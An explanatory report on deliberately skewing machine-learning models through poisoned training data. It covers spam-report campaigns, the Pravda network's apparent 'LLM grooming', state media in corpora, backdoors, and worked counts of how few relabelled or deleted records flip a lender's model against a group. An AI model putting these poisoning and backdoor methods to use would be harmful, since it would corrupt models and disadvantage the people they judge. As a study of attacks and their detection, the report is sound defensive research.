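# Deliberate skewing of AI models through training data, and what bias-detection tools can show

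## What is model skewing, and how does it differ from ordinary bias in data?

Model skewing means deliberately altering, adding or withholding training data so that a machine-learning model's general pattern of decisions or answers shifts in a chosen direction. For example, a lending model might turn down more applicants from one group, a spam filter might let one sender's mail through, or a chatbot might recommend one company's products. Skewing is a form of data poisoning, which covers any deliberate change to training data meant to change what a model learns. Computer-security researchers have studied poisoning for two decades. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack to 2006 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Research on fairness in automated decisions developed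 separately and has mostly dealt with unintended bias.

A skewed model can still score well on overall accuracy, the figure that developers watch most closely. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a bank's applicants, and skewing changes the model's decisions on a fifth of the group from correct approvals to wrong refusals. If its other decisions stay the same, its overall accuracy falls by one percentage point.

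### How a model learns from examples

Most models that make decisions come from supervised learning, in which developers supply examples with the answers attached. Each example pairs a description (an applicant's income, debts and years in work) with a label (repaid or defaulted). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions disagree with the labels as little as possible. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write this as a search for the function *f* that minimises

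Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

Here *x* is the description, *y* the label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction, summed over every record in the training set. The second term penalises needlessly complicated functions, and λ sets how heavily. In this basic form every record carries the same weight, whoever wrote it, and no part of the sum depends on whether a label is true. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way of getting true labels, and a poisoner attacks that assumption.

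If income and debt were the only facts about each applicant, one could plot the applicants on a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other. The trained model in effect draws a line, called the decision boundary, and approves people on one side and refuses those on the other. With hundreds of facts per applicant, the boundary becomes a surface that nobody can draw, but it works the same way. A false label adds a penalty that pushes the boundary, and enough false labels in one region can move it there while leaving it nearly unchanged elsewhere. An altered record is a training example that someone has relabelled, edited or planted on purpose, and the poisoning rate is the share of all training records that are altered.

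Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages, and the training data for different stages comes from very different suppliers. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text, much of it scraped from the public web. The correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so this stage needs no labellers, and anyone who publishes a web page could supply training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens.

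Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Typically, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training follows. People compare alternative answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In the pipeline for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model that the NIST taxonomy uses as its example, the pre-training data is plentiful but low in quality, while the human-written data in every later stage is scarce but high in quality. One contractor may therefore account for a noticeable share of a preference dataset, whereas one web page makes up a tiny share of a pre-training corpus. Whether influence over the model depends on that share is an empirical question.

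Developers save copies of a model partway through training, called checkpoints, and may resume training from them or compare them later. They also train smaller "student" models on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Those outputs can pass on any lean the teacher has.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey that draws on the defence of Gmail, defines "model skewing" as an attempt to pollute training data so that a classifier's boundary between good and bad input moves in the attacker's favour. His example is spammers who report spam as legitimate mail, which some groups have tried on Gmail at scale. Bursztein classes false complaints against other people's content separately, as "feedback weaponization", but the two differ mainly in who gets hurt. When false complaints become training labels,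 they move the boundary in the same way, so it seems better to count them as skewing too.

OWASP (2023), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, defines model skewing more broadly. Entry ML08:2023 in its top ten for machine learning covers any case where an attacker manipulates the distribution of the training data (the mix of cases and labels in it) and so causes the model "to behave in an undesirable way". The definition doesn't require a boundary or a particular beneficiary. In OWASP's example, a would-be borrower feeds a lender's retraining system false reports about high-risk applicants approved in the past, to improve their own odds of getting a loan. OWASP misdescribes the result as predictions skewed "towards low-risk applicants", which would hardly help a risky borrower. It presumably means that risky applicants come to look safe.

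OWASP has a separate entry for data poisoning, ML02:2023, which it defines almost exactly as it defines model skewing, but without the word "distribution". One of its examples is an attacker who bribes labellers to mislabel email, which Bursztein would surely call skewing, so the distinction between the two entries should not be given much weight. The definition at the start of this section takes from Bursztein the idea that the skew has a chosen direction, and from OWASP a broader scope, so it also covers a language model that favours a product without sorting anything into good and bad.

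For the loan scenario, OWASP rates skewing as easy to exploit and difficult to detect, because testers may not readily notice it. These scores illustrate one invented case and are not based on measurements.

### Attacks that resemble skewing

Some attackers poison training data only to break the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it degrades predictions overall until the system is useless. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, for instance, the filters began to block legitimate mail. The damage is so large that developers can usually detect it from standard performance figures. Skewing is harder to detect this way because it confines the damage to cases that have little effect on average performance.

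A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, which is a particular word or pattern, appears in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, a small patch added to an image caused a classifier to assign the image to a class the attacker had chosen. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input that carries the trigger. A skewed model has no trigger and leans in ordinary use for everyone, so in principle anyone who measures the right quantity can observe the lean.

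Targeted poisoning falls between these and changes the model's prediction on a few chosen cases. Researchers have extended it to whole subpopulations whose members share certain features, which is the closest match in the NIST taxonomy to skewing a classifier against a group. However, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's security objective and has no category for a general slant in a model's answers.

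Other attackers leave the training data alone. They can manipulate the inputs to a trained model, which is called evasion. Bursztein describes a spammer who hid reputable domain names in a part of the message that Gmail did not display, which led the unchanged filter to misclassify the message as legitimate. Attackers can also edit the model itself. RAND's *Model Manipulation* covers insiders, suppliers and intruders who alter a model's parameters or architecture directly. The altered model may show the same bias as one skewed through its training data, but an inspector who examined only that data would find nothing wrong.

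### What "bias" means, and what engineers mean by "skew"

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A biased estimate misses in the same direction on average, like a scale that reads two kilos heavy. Taking more readings from the same scale does not remove the error.

In discrimination research, bias means unequal treatment of groups. A checker divides people by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and compares what happens to each group. The usual measures are the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and the true positive rate, the share of a group's deserving members who receive it. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's. A checker can compute any of these for everyone at once or for a slice, meaning a subset such as one group in one district. A developer can also train a model under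 a fairness constraint, a condition that keeps the gap between groups small.

When people call a language model biased, they often mean that its answers lean towards a party, a country or a brand. True positive rates are of little use here, because questions such as which airline is best often have no agreed right answer.

A model can be biased in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model trained on the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers could have no statistical error when measured against those decisions, and so reproduce their unequal treatment in full. This is what people usually mean by ordinary bias in data. It reaches the model through the labels, as deliberate skew does, but nobody wrote, changed or removed the records in order to influence a model. The loan officers may well have discriminated on purpose, but they did so to affect the loans.

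The term is confusing because engineers also use "skew" for problems that involve no attacker. Most learning methods rest on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that training data and live data come from the same distribution. When this assumption fails from the first day of use, engineers call the problem training-serving skew. *Model Skewing in Production*, a technical blog post by AxisCoreTech, applies "model skewing" to a gradual mismatch, where the world changes after training. A lender that trains a model on city applicants and then opens rural branches has a mismatch between its training and live data, even if its records describe the city applicants accurately.

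Barreno and colleagues point out that real data often breaks the stationarity assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break it too. A gap between training data and live data is therefore little evidence of what caused it.

### Who can alter the data

Many people handle training data before a model sees it, and their reach varies a good deal.

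- Users who give feedback can reach only the records they submit, and only where the developer retrains on them. They make up for this with numbers or with many accounts.
- Web publishers can reach pre-training text. Some datasets are lists of links, so whoever controls a page when the developer downloads it decides what goes in, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list. A publisher has no control over filtering, or over what everyone else writes.
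- Labelling contractors can reach the labels, and for language models the sample answers and the preference comparisons. They usually do not choose which examples they see.
- Dataset suppliers can reach everything in the set they sell or give away, descriptions and labels alike. Participants in federated learning, where many organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data, are suppliers of a kind, each in control of a share.
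- Insiders, such as the engineers who collect and clean the data, can potentially reach every stage. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide to securing AI systems while they are being built, includes preference datasets and reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour in training) among the things to protect from tampering. An insider with enough access could also skip the data and edit the model.
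- The developer can reach all of this, and also chooses the tests.

eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, part of an open textbook, lists both removing data and adding malicious samples as ways to manipulate training. Users and publishers can withhold only their own contributions, but a supplier, an insider or the developer can remove other people's records. They could drop the records of a group's successful borrowers, for example, and every remaining record would still be true.

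A developer that tilts its own model fits awkwardly into the security literature. Barreno and colleagues model the problem as a game in which an attacker alters or selects data and a defender chooses the training procedure. Here the developer is both attacker and defender, so controls on outside access do not stop it. People can also dispute whether its choice of data counts as skewing or as product design, particularly for a chatbot, whose makers have to choose how it answers.

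### Intent leaves no mark of its own

Two hypothetical lenders each have an archive of 20,000 past decisions. At the first, loan officers in one district refused 200 creditworthy minority applicants out of prejudice. At the second, the officers approved the same 200 people, but someone later changed those approvals to refusals. The poisoning rate is zero at the first lender and 1% at the second, yet the two files can be identical. The same training procedure will then produce the same model from either file, up to chance variation in the training run. Any test that uses only the data or the model must therefore give both lenders the same result. OWASP comes close to acknowledging this in its skewing entry, which lists data bias, incorrect sampling and manipulation by an attacker as possible causes of a single weakness.

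*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar formal result for backdoors. It shows that without structural information about the training data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in the data naturally. The paper also presents a detector that works under the added assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The indistinguishability result concerns triggers and does not automatically apply to group bias. If anything, skew against a group looks harder to detect, because real discrimination already produces the kind of patterns a poisoner would want to imitate.

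To tell the two lenders apart, an investigator has to look outside the file, for example at an access log, an earlier copy of the archive, the original application forms, or a reference set. A reference set is a group of held-out examples whose labels people trust because someone collected and guarded them separately. A reference set of repayment outcomes would show that both archives treat the 200 applicants wrongly, but the investigator would need the log or the earlier copy to learn which lender had an intruder.

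## Has deliberate skewing happened outside the laboratory?

Outsiders seldom see the logs that would reveal tampering. To show that an attempt worked, someone must also compare the model before and after training on the altered records, which usually only the developer can do. The public record therefore includes many attempts but little evidence of their effects.

### Spam reports at Gmail

The clearest attempts at deliberate skewing have come from spammers. Gmail received false "not spam" reports in at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein. The scale is good evidence of intent, since honest users have little reason to mark that much spam as "not spam".

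Bursztein's account doesn't show whether the campaigns worked. He doesn't say how many of the false reports reached the training set, whether Google retrained the filter on them, or whether more spam got through afterwards. He advises developers to limit how many training examples any one user can contribute, which suggests that Gmail trains on user reports. Such a limit may have stopped the campaigns, or they may have been too small to matter, or they may have worked for a while.

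He also describes how 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. Nothing in his account suggests that a model learned from the ratings.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist abuse. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability. It is unclear whether users' messages changed the model itself, although Tay has become a stock example of data poisoning. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to repeat, which involves no learning. Other posts were Tay's own replies, and users' messages may well have shaped those. The messages could have changed the model's parameters, or Tay could have stored phrases and reused them. Microsoft does not appear to have published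 a technical account that would settle which.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has attracted far more attention than either. It is a large group of websites that republish and mass-translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and is unrelated to the newspaper of that name. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025. NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* reports that the network had 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active.

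The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, thinks the Pravda network publishes mainly for web crawlers, so that language models will pick up its claims. Its researchers coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. In their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they refer cautiously to "potential intent". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that some propagandists want this outcome, but it doesn't establish the motive of Pravda's operators.

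Alarm about the network's effects began with a NewsGuard audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in another 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

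Some news outlets presented this as a finding about training, as Meduza did in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In their summary, however, Sadeghi and Blachez refer to the chatbots' "retrieved data" and mention search results as well as web crawlers.

A chatbot with live search looks up web pages after the user asks a question and writes its answer from them, without changing its parameters. If Pravda reaches users only by this route, nobody has skewed a model in the sense used here, and the company that runs the chatbot can block the sites. Blocking would not help if the articles had already shaped the model in training. The only fix then would be a full and very expensive retrain, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

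#### The case for search and scarce sources

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition of false claims than NewsGuard had. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

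Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, published neither the full set nor its coding rules, and mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as false. The objection about mixing up claims seems to conflict with The Decoder's breakdown, which has a separate category for answers that identified the disinformation, but outsiders can't check who is right without the coding rules.

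The team instead attributes the references to Pravda to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published so little that a search mostly returns poor ones. Of the 34 references, 14 came from prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts the team had written to match very specific claims found only in Pravda stories. They argue that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda would have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

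This inference seems weaker than the rest of the study. A model that had learned from Pravda's articles would also be most likely to repeat them on obscure topics, because it would have learned about well-covered topics from many better articles too. The references are stronger evidence that the chatbots found the articles by searching. A chatbot that cites a real web page has usually just looked it up, and the team found no made-up addresses.

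However, Pravda links explain few of the falsehoods, since 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't use one as support. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the references to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have found other bad sources, guessed, gone along with the wording of the prompt, or learned the claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and say they can't fully rule out hallucination (a model making things up).

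NewsGuard's position has since moved closer to theirs. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, accepts that chatbots do well on heavily reported events, such as the massacre at Bucha, and badly where credible coverage is thin. She maintains that propagandists fill the gaps on purpose. Both sides could be right about this, since a shortage of good sources says little about the motives of whoever supplies the bad ones. She also cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. (NewsGuard sells a product meant to keep such claims out of chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.)

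Some of Sadeghi's own examples suggest that chatbots found false stories through search. After a Russian strike on 17 January 2025, Russian state media circulated a story that it had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Several chatbots repeated the story within months. Any model that had finished training before the strike must have got it from a search or from the user's question. By May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda sites. That is roughly what one would expect if companies had blocked the Pravda domains and searches had returned the next results instead.

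Most later reports describe the same pattern. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) found Pravda articles among the sources listed by Grok and Claude. In NewsGuard's 2026 audit of Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, a Pravda page was the source for a false story about typhus on an aircraft carrier. Not every tester reproduced the problem. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal check, which it described as anecdotal, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's test claims as false.

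#### Asking with search switched off

A fairly simple test would separate the two routes. The tester asks a model the same question with search on and with search off, repeating each version many times because answers vary. If a false claim appears only with search on, it almost certainly came from the retrieved pages. If it also appears with search off, it came from the model, although it may be only a guess or a repetition of a leading question's premise.

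To check for that, the tester can mix in false claims that nobody has published and see how often the model accepts them. The tester can also compare the model with an older one trained before the story existed. If the newer model accepts Pravda's claims clearly more often than the older one, and the two accept the invented claims about equally often, training becomes the more likely explanation.

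Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions to see what ordinary users see, and they report no run with search off. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers about Pravda's claims with search on and off.

DFRLab came closest. It tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and ran it without search. When the researchers typed in the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

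The method can't yet provide evidence about Pravda, because this model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. It also measures how well a model remembers text, which is different from whether the model's answers are slanted. A model can recite an article and still call its claims false when asked about them.

A page's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that a model was trained on it. The archive had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta filters its data before training and may have removed them. The archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, but a single monthly release contains around 2 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would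 make up about 0.002% of it.

DFRLab nevertheless thinks they will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment tested a planted trigger rather than a general slant. DFRLab also argues that a small amount of text could matter more on topics or in languages where little else exists. This seems more persuasive, but DFRLab hasn't measured the effect for Pravda.

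Larger published counts need to be read with caution. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* found nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, and almost 22,000 in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered training set from Nvidia. But the counts go back to 2013, a decade before the English-language Pravda site began to fill with articles, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, and the counts may well include them. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

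Skewed material can also reach models less directly, through Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes editors who used Pravda pages as sources for articles. Nobody has shown how much of this material ended up in a model.

### State media in training corpora

Researchers know more about the effects of state-controlled news in general. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from such media 3–10% of the time,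 at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

The team then measured a model before and after training, a comparison missing from the Pravda dispute. They continued the pre-training of Llama-2-13b, an open Meta model, on state-coordinated articles and asked both versions political questions about China. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. This figure measures how often the retrained model's answers were more pro-government, but not by how much. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

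The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine human raters compared answers given in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in the national language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. State media is a plausible cause of both patterns, but other text in those languages may also favour the government, for instance because people living under censorship write cautiously. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-country result is a correlation.

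This mostly isn't skewing as defined here. Governments controlled newspapers long before anyone trained language models, and they wrote most of this material to influence people. But Waight and colleagues warn that states now have a stronger reason to use their media to influence models. A government that did so could publish much the same articles as before.

A larger audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), traced state and public media through FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web text. Among the English pages from these media, the share from government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state and public media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying these shares shows that government-controlled outlets grew only from about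 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%.

The figures for smaller languages are more worrying. State media makes up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, well over half of that state media comes from controlled outlets. A government that wanted to skew what models learn in Uyghur would face far less competing text than one writing in English.

Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in the controlled share after mid-2024 to publishers who blocked crawlers from collecting their pages. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while controlled outlets lost far fewer. The independent publishers presumably wanted to protect their work, not to skew the training data.

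In a search experiment, the same team gave a model a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes. Its answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. The team did not train the model on the articles, so retrieval alone can produce the kind of bias that people have blamed on poisoned training data.

### Poisoning as open protest

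Some people openly say they are poisoning AI. Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes changes to an image that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's aim as making future systems less useful. That aim is closer to availability poisoning than to skewing, since it favours no group, product or view.

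The skewing in these cases was clearly deliberate, but the evidence of its effect is again weak. The University of Chicago researchers who built Nightshade reported that fewer than a hundred altered images could change what the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for a given prompt. But they trained the affected models themselves and knew that the altered images were in the training data. An artist who posts altered pictures online can't know whether a company collected them, filtered them out or diluted them among millions of others. No one seems to have published a measurement of harm to a commercial model from either Nightshade or Poison Fountain.

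### Developers who choose the slant

Users sometimes accuse a company of slanting its own chatbot. Such a slant may come from the system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation and can rewrite without changing the training data. Documents that show a developer changing the training data to steer a model's views are rarer.

One developer has published such a document. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built a multilingual model called TildeOpen and removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, including material from the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that unfiltered data would teach the model one-sided content, such as justifications of military aggression. Strictly speaking, this is skewing, and a developer that quietly removed criticism of its own government would be using the same technique. Most people would call Tilde's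 filtering sensible curation, though, and because Tilde disclosed it, others can dispute it.

A developer's choice of data does not reliably produce the expected lean. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models with a common base. Developers had fine-tuned three of them for Ukrainian or Russian users. Kamińska and Klynina questioned the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten contested wartime narratives. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. They attribute the results more to the make-up of the training text, its coverage of each language and the format of the questions than to the community a model was meant for.

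### How many cases show a measured change

None of the outside campaigns, from Gmail to Nightshade, has a published before-and-after measurement of a deployed model. Waight and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, but they did the training themselves. The lack of published measurements offers limited reassurance, because the companies best placed to measure an effect have little reason to publish what they find. Google could have compared its spam filter before and after each of the 2017–18 campaigns. Bursztein recommends that kind of comparison but gives no results.

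## How can a few altered records change what a classifier learns?

Training minimises a classifier's average error over all its records, but in a flexible model each decision depends mostly on the records of similar people. Suppose the model can change its decision about one small group of applicants without changing any other decision, and the training file lists *g* of them as "repaid" and *d* as "defaulted". Approving the whole group produces *d* errors and refusing it produces *g*, so the model will refuse the group once *d* exceeds *g*, however many records the file holds about other people. To reverse an approval, an intruder has to overcome only the margin within that group, *g* − *d*, which is small where honest records are few or evenly divided.

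Decision trees work roughly this way. A tree sorts the records into small groups, such as applicants in one district with an income below some figure, and gives each group the most common label among its records. Logistic regression is much less local. It fits one straight boundary to all the data, so moving the boundary for one set of applicants usually changes the decisions for others too.

### A loan example

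A lender has 10,000 records of past applicants, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, 60% repaid. One district has 400 applicants from group B, of whom 240 repaid and 160 defaulted. An intruder relabels the 240 who repaid as defaults, for a poisoning rate of 2.4% of all records.

The lender then trains a flexible model that can tell the groups apart, either because group membership is one of its inputs or because other facts, such as a street name, reveal it. Suppose the model matches every label in the file. It will refuse every group B applicant in the district, because the file no longer shows any who repaid. Measured against the true labels, it is wrong about 240 people out of 10,000, so its accuracy is still 97.6%.

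The lender might not see even that small loss of accuracy, because developers usually test a model on records set aside from the same file. If the intruder altered the file before the lender split it, the test labels are false in the same way as the training labels, and the model scores 100%.

The 2.4% figure also understates the change. The 240 altered records are 60% of the records for group B in that district. The poisoning rate is low only because the other 9,600 records describe other people. In a flexible model, those records do little to offset the false ones.

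### Relabelling, adding and withholding

An intruder can also add false defaults or delete true repayments, but relabelling requires the fewest changes. Relabelling a record moves it from one side of the local vote to the other, which changes the margin by two, while adding or deleting a record changes it by one.

This is easy to count with a simpler model than the lender's. Suppose the model uses only each applicant's group and district, and makes the same decision for everyone who shares both. The unaltered file has 240 approvals and 160 refusals for group B in the district, so the model approves all 400. The table gives the smallest change that would make it refuse them all.

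| Change to the file | Records involved | Poisoning rate | Are the records in the file true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel repayments as defaults | 41 | 0.41% | 41 are false |
| Add false defaults | 81 | 0.80% | 81 are false |
| Delete true repayments | 81 | 0% | All are true |

The crude model classified 60% of all applicants correctly before the change and 59.2% afterwards. A model that also used people's incomes and debts would be harder to skew, because it could separate most of the 240 good borrowers from the 160 bad ones. The intruder would then have to make recorded defaults outnumber repayments in groups of similar people who had nearly all repaid.

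Withholding records has a poisoning rate of zero because the deleted records are no longer in the training data. It is probably the least reliable method in models that generalise broadly. When a model has few records of good borrowers from group B in one district, it can generalise from group B elsewhere or from group A in the same district, and most of those people repaid. Deleting records doesn't contradict that evidence the way planted defaults do.

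Researchers have tested withholding records far less than adding them, and the closest recent test didn't concern a protected group. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the label of a new table row from labelled rows supplied at the time of use, without further training. In one experiment, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model received. Filling up to 20% of the 2,000 rows with hard cases, close to the boundary between the two classes, did not systematically reduce accuracy.

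This is weak evidence that withholding is harmless. The attacker chose equal numbers of hard cases from each class, whereas someone skewing a lender's model would remove one group's successes. Overall accuracy is also a poor test, since it would hardly change in the loan example.

### What one false record can do

The most direct recent evidence that the effect is local comes from *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026). Across 30 public datasets, each with at most 2,400 labelled rows for the model to learn from, Alparslan replaced one row with an exact copy of a target case, but with the wrong label. He then measured how often this reversed a previously correct prediction.

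| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one false copy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 98.7% |
| TabPFN (tabular foundation model) | 65% |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 53% |
| CatBoost (trees that correct one another's errors in turn) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three falsely labelled copies of a row changed almost all of the two foundation models' predictions for such rows. On other rows, the models' AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which a perfect model scores 1, changed by at most 0.001 on average. Copies with the correct label reversed only one correct prediction in the whole study, so the false labels caused the reversals. In the two foundation models, a single correctly labelled copy corrected most of the predictions that had been wrong.

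Genuine records near a target case protected it. A few target cases already had a genuine duplicate in the data with the true label, and a single false copy never outweighed that duplicate, as expected from the local vote.

Besides adding its own vote, a false record can make other people's true records count for more. TabPFN makes its prediction by giving each labelled row a weight, and Alparslan read those weights directly. Where one false copy reversed a prediction, it received only 31% of the weight on average. Honest rows from the wrong class received another 45%, up from 11% before the attack.

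These experiments changed the outcome for one person at a time, and an exact copy is the easiest kind of false record to find. For the foundation models, the rows aren't strictly training data, although they serve the same purpose. The difference matters to investigators because these models use the rows only when making a prediction, so an intruder can delete the false row afterwards. Logistic regression, the only model that was barely affected, was also the least accurate on unaltered data.

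False labels do much less damage when they are not concentrated on a single case. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled some of the attack traffic in a network-security dataset as harmless. With 10% of the rows relabelled, both TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL still classified more than 99% of test cases correctly. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy fell to 98.9% and TabICL's to 88.2%, with large differences between runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers 49 datasets and includes an attack that relabels the most central rows, which might be expected to do the most damage. This attack lowered TabPFN's average accuracy from 85.4% to 82.8%, and that of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, from 82.8% to 78.2%.

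Nassiri and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only ten rows out of 2,000. Both models then classified more than 95% of the malicious cases that carried the trigger as harmless. The trigger was an artificial pattern far outside the normal range of the data, so there were presumably no genuine records near the planted ones to offset their effect.

### Attacks that widen the gap between groups

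Neither Alparslan nor Nassiri and colleagues measured a gap between protected groups. Most of the work that does so is several years old and uses simpler models. It began with Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, who treat skewing as an optimisation problem with two levels:

maximise *G*(θ\*) over *P*, where θ\* minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ)

Here *D* is the honest data, *P* the planted records, θ the model's parameters and *L* the ordinary training penalty. The inner level is the developer's training, which finds the best parameters θ\* for whatever data it receives. At the outer level, the attacker tries to widen the gap *G* between the groups. The attacker controls only *P*, and so can influence the model only through the developer's training. Solans and colleagues use a smooth stand-in for the gap that rises as the model refuses more of the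 disadvantaged group and approves more of the advantaged one.

The researchers tested the attack on a classifier that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, using records of 6,167 people from Broward County, Florida. The more records they planted, the wider the gap became, while they describe the effect on accuracy as more modest. An existing attack designed only to lower accuracy had much less effect on the gap. Lowering a model's accuracy and skewing it therefore seem to require different planted records.

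An attacker who lacks the developer's model and data can build a substitute model from similar data and choose records that skew it. This "black-box" attack also worked, but its results became erratic once the planted share passed about 20%, which is about eight times the poisoning rate in the loan example. In some cases the gap widened further, but accuracy fell so sharply that a developer could easily have noticed.

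Solans and colleagues also ran the attack on artificial data. The poisoned model wrongly refused slightly fewer members of the disadvantaged group than before, but the gap between the groups still widened because it wrongly approved many more members of the advantaged group. Someone who looked only for extra refusals would have missed this. The effect was stronger where the two groups already differed more in the original data, so ordinary disparities can make deliberate skewing easier.

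Records chosen to skew logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had a more limited effect on decision trees and random forests. Alparslan's results, however, suggest that tree-based models are not safer, since the random forest was the easiest model to reverse and logistic regression the hardest.

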